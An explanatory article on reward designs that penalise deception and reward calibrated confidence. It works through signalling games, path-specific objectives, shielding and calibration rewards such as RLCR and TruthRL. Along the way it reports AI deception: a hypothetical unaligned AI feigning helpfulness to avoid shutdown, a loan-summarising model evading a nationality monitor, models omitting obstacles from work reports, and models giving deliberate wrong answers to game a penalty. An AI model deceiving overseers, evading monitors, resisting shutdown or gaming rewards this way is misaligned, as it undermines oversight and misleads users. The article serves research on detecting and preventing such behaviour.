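# Reward functions that penalise deception and reward accurate models of other agents' beliefs

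## How a reward can refer to claims, beliefs and truth

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into a choice of action. Over many thousands of actions, the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more frequent. The designer writes the formula for the reward and can penalise dishonesty by subtracting from the reward, but must first define dishonesty in terms the formula can compute.

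Deception requires agents that know different things, so researchers study it in partially observable multi-agent games, where several agents act in one environment, each sees only part of it, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. The agents can make claims to one another in words, by stating a confidence, or through actions that work as signals. The reward usually has several components, called reward terms, which the designer adds to or subtracts from the reward for the task. An intrinsic reward is a term that the training procedure computes in addition to the reward from the game.

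In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model showed more deception than its predecessor in those tests and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, that November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

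### A locked door

Suppose a door is locked, agent A believes it is unlocked, and agent B knows both that it is locked and what A believes. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, though the printed version accidentally swaps "locked" and "unlocked" in the part about B. To give B a motive, suppose also that the two agents are racing for an exit and B gains 2 points if A wastes time on the locked door.

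A reward for B could draw on six quantities, here with invented numbers:

- the truth, which is 1 because the door is locked (0 would mean unlocked);
- B's own belief, a probability of 1 that the door is locked;
- B's claim, which is 1 if B says "locked", 0 if B says "unlocked", and something between if B states a confidence;
- A's belief, a probability of 0.2 that the door is locked;
- A's trust in B, the probability of 0.9 that A gives to B's claims being right;
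- B's prediction of A's belief, which is 0.3.

B's belief about the door is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. B's prediction of what A believes is a second-order belief. It can be correct even when A is wrong, in which case B knows what A mistakenly believes. The wider ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others, and to use those attributions in reasoning, is called theory of mind.

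A lie is a claim that the speaker does not believe, made so that the listener will believe it. B lies by telling A "It's unlocked" after seeing someone turn the key to lock the door. If B had not seen the key turn, the same claim would be an honest mistake. Deception is broader than lying, and means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. B can deceive A without lying by truthfully remarking that someone came through the door ten minutes ago, when someone has locked it since.

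The gaps between the quantities differ across these cases and a few similar ones. In the table, the gap between claim and truth depends only on what was actually claimed, so the remark about the earlier visitor counts as true.

| What happens | Claim and B's belief | Claim and truth | A's belief and truth | A's belief and B's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B lies and A believes it | gap | gap | gap | gap |
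| B is honestly mistaken and A believes it | none | gap | gap | none |
| B misleads A with a true remark | none | none | gap | gap |
| B lies and A sees through it | gap | gap | none | none |
| B tells the truth and A rejects it | none | none | gap | gap |
| B, wrongly thinking the door unlocked, says "locked" to keep A away | gap | none | none | gap |

A reward that penalises the gap between B's claim and the truth penalises a lie and an honest mistake equally, and misses remarks that are true but misleading. Penalising the false belief left in A, which some researchers call belief misalignment, covers misleading remarks, as well as silence that leaves A's error uncorrected. But it still penalises an honest mistake as much as a lie. To distinguish the two, the reward must compare B's own belief with either B's claim or A's belief, so the designer needs some way of reading what B believes.

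The misleading remark and the rejected truth have identical rows, so the gaps at a single moment can't distinguish a deceptive speaker from a listener who rejects the truth. The two cases differ in how B's words change A's belief. A's probability that the door is locked might fall from 0.2 to 0.1 after the remark about the visitor, but rise from 0.2 to 0.25 if B plainly says "It's locked" and A distrusts B. A designer who wants to penalise B for A's false belief should therefore compare that belief with what it would have been without the message, so that B isn't penalised for errors A already had.

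Omission is a current problem in language models. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with its November release, OpenAI reported that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a passage quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A checker that compared every sentence of such a work report with a log of the model's actions could find each one true, but the user would still believe that the work had gone smoothly.

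### Deception without a readable intention

None of the gaps measures intention, though intention is part of the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to define deception. Defining it as making false statements leaves out misleading truths and makes deception hard to distinguish from error. Keeping intention in the definition requires evidence of intention. Some researchers use a language model's written-out reasoning as that evidence, but the survey treats it as uncertain whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

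Chen and colleagues prefer a functional definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the sender gains or could gain from the action. The last row of the table can count as deception under this definition, because A's belief differs from B's even though A's belief is true. Under the intentional definition, it is a failed attempt at deception, because B meant to give A a false belief but gave A a true one.

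To distinguish deception from honest error, the survey adds signs of strategic behaviour that an outside observer can check. The signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it should recur in similar situations, and controlled interventions should show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. In the door game, one could run many rounds and vary whether B gains from A's delay. A mistaken B would say "unlocked" equally often either way. If B says it mainly when it gains from the delay, honest error seems a much less likely explanation.

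That test is sound for an evaluator who can compare many rounds. It is harder to use as a reward, because training requires a score for each round as it happens, and a single round does not reveal a pattern. Designers mostly use the gaps instead.

### Reading a belief out of a network

The training procedure can compute the gaps that involve beliefs only if it can read those beliefs. Oguntola and colleagues build readable beliefs into the network that chooses an agent's action. The network passes the agent's observations through an intermediate layer in which designated units stand for statements such as "the door is locked". During training, the procedure compares these units with the actual state of the world and corrects them. The rest of the network picks an action from the belief units and a residual, which is a compressed summary of whatever else the agent observed.

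If the residual also carries information about the door, the network can act on that information and ignore the belief units, so that the readable belief no longer drives behaviour. Oguntola and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the residual and the belief units statistically independent. The reward creates a second risk, because an agent that gets more reward for displaying a certain belief may learn to display it. To prevent this, the belief units learn only from the true state of the world, and the reward cannot reshape them. A designer who penalised the gap between claim and belief would need the same precaution, since an agent could otherwise close the gap by changing the displayed belief to match the lie.

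The method also depends on centralised training, in which the training procedure has access to every agent's observations and beliefs, though each agent later acts on its own. The reward for B can therefore include a comparison with A's belief even though B never sees that belief. After training, nobody needs access to A's belief, so the agents can play alongside people or agents of a different design. If people take part in training, however, the designer has to ask for a human listener's belief or estimate it, because a human has no labelled unit for the door.

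### Putting a number on a gap

Squared error is the square of the difference between two numbers. B predicts that A's probability is 0.3 and the actual figure is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a true-or-false statement, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to the correct answer. A gave a probability of 0.2 to the door being locked, which it was, so the cross-entropy is 1.61. A probability of 0.9 would have given 0.11. Oguntola and colleagues use squared error for beliefs about continuous quantities and cross-entropy for beliefs about discrete ones. The choice matters most for overconfident agents, because the squared error between two probabilities never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy grows without limit as an agent approaches certainty in something false.

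Both measures give proper scoring rules when applied to a stated probability and the actual outcome. A proper scoring rule rewards a stated probability so that the speaker's expected reward is highest when it states the probability it believes. Suppose B is 70% sure that the door is locked, and its penalty is the squared error of the probability it states. If B states 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If B states 1, its penalty is 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, so its expected penalty is 0.30. Any statement other than 0.7 gives an expected penalty above 0.21.

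The unsquared difference is not proper. B's average penalty would be 0.42 for stating its actual belief of 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so a designer who used it would train agents to exaggerate.

Proper scoring rules partly avoid the problem of having to know what a speaker believes. They compare only the claim with the truth, yet the speaker does best by reporting its own belief. An honestly mistaken speaker still gets a lower score, but it has no reason to lie. This guarantee holds only if nothing else the speaker gains depends on the claim, a condition that fails in the race for the exit.

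### A schematic reward

The pieces fit together in one line:

reward for B = task reward − α × (claim–truth gap) − β × (trust–reliability gap) + γ × (second-order accuracy)

The Greek letters are weights that the designer sets. Reliability is the share of B's past claims that turned out right. The formula is illustrative, and a search found no published system with all of these terms. Oguntola and colleagues, for example, add only one weighted term to the task reward, equal to minus the average error in predicting other agents' beliefs.

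This example uses squared error for each gap, defines second-order accuracy as 1 minus the squared error of B's prediction, and sets all three weights to 1. If six of B's last ten claims were right, A's trust of 0.9 exceeds B's reliability of 0.6, and the trust term subtracts 0.09 from B's reward. B's prediction of A's belief adds 0.99. With those two figures fixed, telling the truth ("It's locked") gives B a total of 0.90. Lying adds 2 from the task and subtracts 1 for the false claim, which gives B a higher total of 1.90.

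Raising α to 3 reverses that, and the lie now yields −0.10. For a yes-or-no claim, any α above 2 is enough. A stated confidence is harder to keep honest. Suppose that B's gain from the task grows in proportion to how far its stated probability falls short of the truth. If B understates by an amount d, it gains 2d and loses 3d² to the penalty, so the best d is one third. B will say that it is 67% sure the door is locked when it is certain. Doubling α halves the understatement, but no finite α removes it, because the penalty for a very small understatement is smaller than the gain.

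The remark about the visitor is true, so the claim term does not penalise it. If the remark misleads A, B receives a reward of 2.90, which is more than it gets for the truth or the lie, however high the designer sets α.

The trust term does not solve this problem, because it compares A's trust with B's record of right and wrong claims, and a speaker who misleads only with true statements keeps a perfect record. The term does discourage B from winning more trust than its record deserves. B can reduce the penalty by becoming more accurate, or by admitting doubt so that A relies on it less. If B has a perfect record and A trusts it completely, B's first lie brings no penalty under this term until the lie enters the record and A's trust exceeds what the record supports.

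The term for second-order accuracy is positive and, unlike the other terms, rewards a skill that honest and deceptive agents share. B must know that A wrongly thinks the door is unlocked, whether B wants to correct the error or exploit it. B can earn the reward by getting better at predicting A's belief or by acting so that A's belief becomes easier to predict. Oguntola and colleagues want both, and have in mind agents that learn to watch one another and to communicate. If A trusts B, however, B can make A's belief about the door easy to predict by telling A either the truth or a lie.

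## A signalling game in which deceiving pays

In the race for the exit, the payoffs were invented and agent B could talk. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents in a game where the potential deceiver cannot talk and can mislead only through its actions. They tested two remedies that involve no penalty, but the game is small enough to work out by hand what a penalty would do.

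### The war game

A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. A target sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, and then either attacks or holds off. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target holds off. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

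| Signaller | Its reward if the target holds off | Its reward if the target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the target attacks if the signaller retreats and holds off if it defends. A strong signaller defends and gets 3. A weak one gets 2 for defending but only 1 for retreating, because retreating brings an attack. The signaller therefore does best by always defending. The target can't improve on its policy either, since nine out of ten signallers that defend are strong, and holding off earns it 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for attacking. This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its policy alone.

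An honest signaller would defend when strong and retreat when weak. Against the same target, it would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while one that always defends would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The target would average 1 with the honest signaller and 0.9 with the one that always defends. When Sahbane and colleagues trained the signaller on the game's payoffs alone, it learned to always defend.

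### Belief and intention read from behaviour

Sahbane and colleagues judge whether this counts as deception by the definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023). *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) sets out the same approach in brief. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows show which variables affect which, together with the probabilities that govern them. In the war game, the variables are the signaller's type, the two decisions and the two rewards. A researcher can change one variable and work out how the agents would then behave. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* keeps intention in its definition of deception, unlike the survey *AI Deception*, and defines both intention and belief by how an agent would behave under such changes.

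An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would act differently if it knew the statement was false. At the equilibrium, the target never attacks. It would still hold off if it knew that the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew that the signaller was weak. So in every game it believes that the signaller is strong, and in one game out of ten that belief is false.

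Ward and colleagues note that philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief. It is coarser than the probabilities in the locked-door example, because the target would count as believing that the signaller is strong at any probability above 0.5, where holding off is the better choice. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

An agent intends an outcome if bringing it about was the reason for its choice of policy. One can test this by guaranteeing the outcome and asking whether some other policy would then have been just as good. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, state the test as an inequality:

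expected reward from the actual policy ≤ expected reward from an alternative policy, with the outcome guaranteed

They add that no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, but he would still start it if he knew the car would be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

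In the war game, the natural alternative to always defending is the honest policy. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0, which is more than the 2.9 from always defending. The signaller therefore intends the target not to attack. The guarantee is needed only when the signaller is weak, because the target doesn't attack an honest strong signaller anyway. Measured against the honest policy, the intention therefore concerns only the one game in ten in which the signaller is weak.

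The signaller deceives the target about a statement if it intends the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the signaller does not itself believe it. A weak signaller that defends meets every condition. The last one has an odd consequence. The weak signaller has seen that it is weak, but it would defend whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength at all. That suffices, because the definition requires only that it not believe it is strong. (In this step Sahbane and colleagues print "weak" where their own definition needs "strong".)

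The definition of deception excludes honest errors. Ward and colleagues describe a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate and who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. The player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire shares it. In another example, a submarine truthfully signals a minefield's position, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course, but not to give it a false belief.

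The locked-door example suggested comparing a listener's belief with what it would have been without the message. In the war game, that comparison would show no difference. The target starts out 90% sure that the signaller is strong, and it stays 90% sure after seeing a defence because every signaller defends. The target loses the information that a retreat would have given it. The test for intention detects this loss because it can compare the signaller's policy with an honest one.

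### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty p from a weak signaller's reward whenever it defends. Defending now earns 2 − p and retreating still earns 1, so the signaller becomes honest only if p is above 1. If p is 0.9, it still defends every time it is weak but earns less. Because the signaller has only two actions, a penalty that is slightly too small doesn't change its behaviour, unlike the penalty on stated confidence in the locked-door example.

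To deter deception, a penalty must exceed what the agent gains by deceiving, so the penalty needed changes with the stakes. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) analyses a game in which a human decides whether to shut down an AI that is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not. The AI gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it. An unaligned AI that pretends to be helpful and is left running gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it acts according to its type and the human shuts it down, it gets −10 + 1 = −9. A penalty would therefore have to exceed 18 to make pretending the worse option. A designer who doesn't know what an agent stands to gain can't tell whether a given penalty is large enough, and one who catches only some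 of the deceptions needs a larger penalty.

In the war game, the designer could get honest signals without detecting deception, by penalising every defence whatever the signaller's type. A penalty above 1 makes a weak signaller retreat. A strong signaller would drop from 3 to 0 by retreating, so it keeps defending as long as the penalty is below 3. Any penalty between 1 and 3 therefore produces honest signals. This works only if honest signallers lose more than deceptive ones by giving up the signal. In the shutdown game, an aligned AI gets 11 for helping and −11 for not helping, so a penalty on all help would have to be between 18 and 22.

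### Removing the reward for influence

Path-specific objectives remove the signaller's gain from the target's decision, whereas a penalty leaves that gain in place and is meant to outweigh it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed them for "delicate state", the parts of the environment that are hard to write a reward for and easy for an agent to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The training procedure scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so changing that state earns the agent nothing.

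In an illustration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent gets 10 for reaching an ice-cream cone by a short path and 1 for taking a long path, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. Farquhar and colleagues score their agent as if the person were still blocking the short path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, their agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the delicate state (here, the person's position) but has no incentive to change it.

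Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked in a case this simple. Their method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

Sahbane and colleagues apply the idea to the war game by deleting the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training. If the target attacks with some fixed probability, the signaller's expected reward from avoiding attack is the same whatever it does. Only the reward of 1 for taking the action that suits its type still depends on its choice, so it learns to retreat when weak. When it later meets the real target, the target responds to the retreat by attacking, and the signaller gets 1.

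This worked because the action a weak signaller prefers for its own sake is also the honest one. If the payoffs were changed so that a weak signaller preferred to defend, it would defend even with the arrow deleted. The target would be just as wrong about the signaller's strength, but this would no longer count as deception under the definition, because the signaller would not be defending in order to avoid an attack. Farquhar and colleagues call the missing property stability. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the side effects it has no incentive to cause are harmless. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

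Sahbane and colleagues' second game exposes a different weakness. A number is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller sees it and announces a number, and the target, who sees only the announcement, bets on the true number. The signaller earns something if the target bets correctly, but in one round out of ten it can earn more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. A deceptive signaller announces the true number in the other nine rounds and the next number up in that one. The target still does best to bet on the announced number, since it is correct 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a guess.

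All of the signaller's reward in this game comes through the target's bet. If the designer deletes the arrow between announcement and bet, every announcement earns the same reward and the agent learns nothing, because truthful reports earned their reward through the same arrow as false ones. The method has the same effect wherever an agent is supposed to inform, teach or persuade. A penalty for false announcements would keep the arrow, and the signaller would learn to report truthfully as long as the penalty exceeded the extra gain from a misdirected bet.

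### Rejecting policies that deceive

Shielding also leaves the route open. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to let an agent learn freely except where an action would endanger safety. The designer writes down what must never happen, and a program uses a rough model of the environment to compute in advance which actions could lead to it. The resulting shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It has to look ahead because a car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge.

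Sahbane and colleagues shield whole policies during training, and the shield forbids deception. The procedure starts from a policy that the designer knows to be safe. It then finds the policy with the highest reward and checks it for deception in every setting, meaning every combination of the facts that chance decides. The shield rejects the candidate if it deceives in any setting. Otherwise, the candidate replaces the old policy and becomes the reference for later checks.

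In the war game, the starting point is the honest policy, which averages 2.8. The candidate policy that always defends yields 2.9. It passes when the signaller is strong, because the target's belief is then true, but fails when the signaller is weak, so the signaller stays honest. The signaller also ends up with the best honest policy in the betting game, where the path-specific agent had learned nothing.

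That is a clear advantage for shielding, but the test is very easy. Both games last a single step, and the target's policy stays fixed while the signaller learns. Sahbane and colleagues say that one can find the best policies by analysis, without training.

### What the deception check needs

Shields usually guard against events that a program can read from the state of the environment. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the forbidden events are an agent stepping into lava and an adversary catching the agent. No single state of the war game shows that the signaller is deceiving. A check for deception has to work out what both agents would have done if the facts, or their knowledge of them, had been different, so the designer needs a causal model of the game that includes the target's reactions. Path-specific objectives need a causal model too, and Farquhar and colleagues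 warn that defining its variables is difficult in real settings. They also show that beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't in general identify the effects their method relies on, although a simulation can supply them.

The result of the check also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the designer uses a reference policy that always retreats. The check counts this policy as safe because the target always attacks and so never believes that the signaller is strong. Guaranteeing no attack would raise the policy's average to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, still less than the 2.9 from always defending. The inequality therefore fails, so the check finds no intention and the shield accepts the deceptive policy. The 2024 definition by Ward and colleagues allows a set of reference policies, and adding the honest policy to that set corrects the result. But the designer has to know what the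 honest policy is, which is easy with two actions and much harder for an agent that writes paragraphs.

The check also covers every possible setting, of which the war game has two and the betting game has six. A game with twenty independent yes-or-no facts would have 1,048,576. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of settings in larger games, but the shield could then miss a policy that deceives only in rare circumstances. In both of their games, the situations where deception benefits the deceiver are rare by design.

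### The test for intention in language models

Ward and colleagues also apply their test for intention to trained systems whose goals the tester doesn't know. Here, the tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. One agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

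With the language model GPT-4, the intervention is a change to the prompt. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana", and it began giving hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user's message already contained the word, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple". These demonstrations use single conversations, so they don't measure how often the model forms intentions.

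The test worked less well in another example, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the intervention changed more than the one outcome it was meant to guarantee. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a related problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that a prompt meant to induce a lie can instead change what the model believes.

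Smith and colleagues also discuss a language model that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which gave the next stage the same signal without triggering the penalty. The penalty therefore failed, whether the model was concealing information from the monitor or had acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly. They lean towards the reflex because the training task was so narrow, but say that telling the two apart needs further investigation.

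Varying whether an agent benefits from a falsehood, as in the repeated door game, could help with such cases. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a version for language models that compares two false answers. A model that has traded shares on inside information can protect its gains by denying the trade, while a model that has not traded does not benefit from falsely admitting to one. Shkolnikov looks at the scores a model gives to possible answers before it picks one, because a random pick can produce a falsehood the model rated unlikely.

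Tests on two families of openly available models gave mixed results. Some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would make it deceptive, while other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. The corresponding intervention in the war game would let the target see the signaller's type. A weak signaller would then get 0 for defending and 1 for retreating, so it would have no reason to pretend.

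## Scoring a language model's answers and stated confidence against the truth

When a question has a known answer, a program compares the model's answer with the answer key and turns the result into a reward. This requires much less than detecting deception in the war game, which took a causal model of both players, or testing GPT-4's intentions, which took carefully altered prompts.

The standard reward of this kind gives a language model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing, and gains nothing by admitting that it guessed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

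reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

### Why the true probability is the best confidence to state

Suppose the model's answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it gets 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1, it gets 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. Understating costs it too, since a stated 0.5 averages 0.35. For any chance p of being right and any stated confidence q, the average works out as

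expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right, as far as it can judge it. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but that wasn't enough to keep agent B honest in the race for the exit, because B also gained from what A believed. Here the only other reward is for correctness, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

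### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The squared-error penalty would be harmful without the reward for correctness. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right loses 0.24 on average even if it states a confidence of 0.6, but it loses nothing if it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on squared error alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets.

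If the designer doubles the weight on the penalty, a model that states its true chance p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative below even odds. A deliberate error with confidence 0 still earns 0, so it becomes the better choice on hard questions. Tan and colleagues tested the doubled penalty on HotpotQA, a set of questions with source texts, after removing some of the texts. Accuracy was 53% on the easiest questions and 10% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone. It fell to zero on a set of difficult maths problems but hardly changed on another maths set, so a model doesn't always learn to make deliberate errors.

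In the locked-door example, a heavier penalty on false claims made lying less attractive, but with RLCR, any penalty weight above 1 makes deliberate errors score higher than genuine attempts on some questions. A logarithmic penalty is riskier because it has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward for correctness can fully offset it. When Tan and colleagues gave it the same weight as correctness, accuracy on the easiest HotpotQA questions fell to 20%. Cutting the weight to about a fifth avoided the collapse.

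### What the penalty changed in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with the untrained model, a model trained only for correctness, and a second model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

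A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The six other sets cover trivia, common sense, science and maths.

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
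|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets, training for correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than before, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this is still large. The model's confidences in several contradictory answers to the same question also added up to more than 1 on these datasets.

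Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. Calibration error on maths was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness alone, at the same accuracy of about 73%. On other subjects it was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with correctness alone, though RLCR's accuracy was slightly lower. A short warm-up, in which the model imitated a stronger model's analyses of uncertainty, lowered calibration error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy there dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

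Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, prompting the correctness-only model to do this analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

### Confidence that is right only on average

A model that is right 60% of the time could state 0.6 for every answer and have no calibration error, but a user couldn't tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 being the score expected by chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 for rewarding correctness alone.

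A newer model, Qwen3-8B, did less well when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained it with RLCR on maths in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Its calibration error fell, but it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one difficult test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

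Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the outputs a model produces during training. Before training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, so low confidences could rarely be rewarded. RLCR mostly moved Qwen3-8B's stated confidence among a few high values.

To fix this, they first have the model imitate a wide range of confidences. Each solution's confidence label is halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a correct solution is labelled 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. Adding this stage improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for five reinforcement learning methods, across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR reward but also uses confidence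 that the model expresses while it is still reasoning.

### Paying nothing for "I don't know"

A designer can also let the model decline to answer instead of stating its confidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.5. The expected reward is 0.2 at p = 0.6 and −0.2 at p = 0.4.

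To set a different threshold t, the designer makes the penalty for a wrong answer t/(1 − t). If the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, the penalty is 9. Tan and colleagues show that RLCR's reward is a weighted average of the scores this scheme would give the model on the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, with more weight on low thresholds. A stated confidence of 0.6 is treated as an instruction to answer when the threshold is below 0.6 and abstain otherwise.

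Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Their training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher than the wrong answer, so training reinforces abstaining.

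With documents, the untrained Llama model answered 48.8% of the CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. Training with the two-way reward raised correct answers to 60.3%, but the model still got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. On a subset of questions that hardly any method could answer, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model answered almost all of them wrongly.

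The model was also more cautious on other question sets. On MuSiQue, where questions take several steps of reasoning, wrong answers fell from 73.7% with the two-way reward to 15.9% with the three-way reward, but correct answers also fell from 26.1% to 15.0%. On grade-school maths, the model gave fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than before training. Another method, R-Tuning, trains a model by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in repeated attempts. For Qwen without documents, R-Tuning scored marginally better than the three-way reward on two of the three other factual sets.

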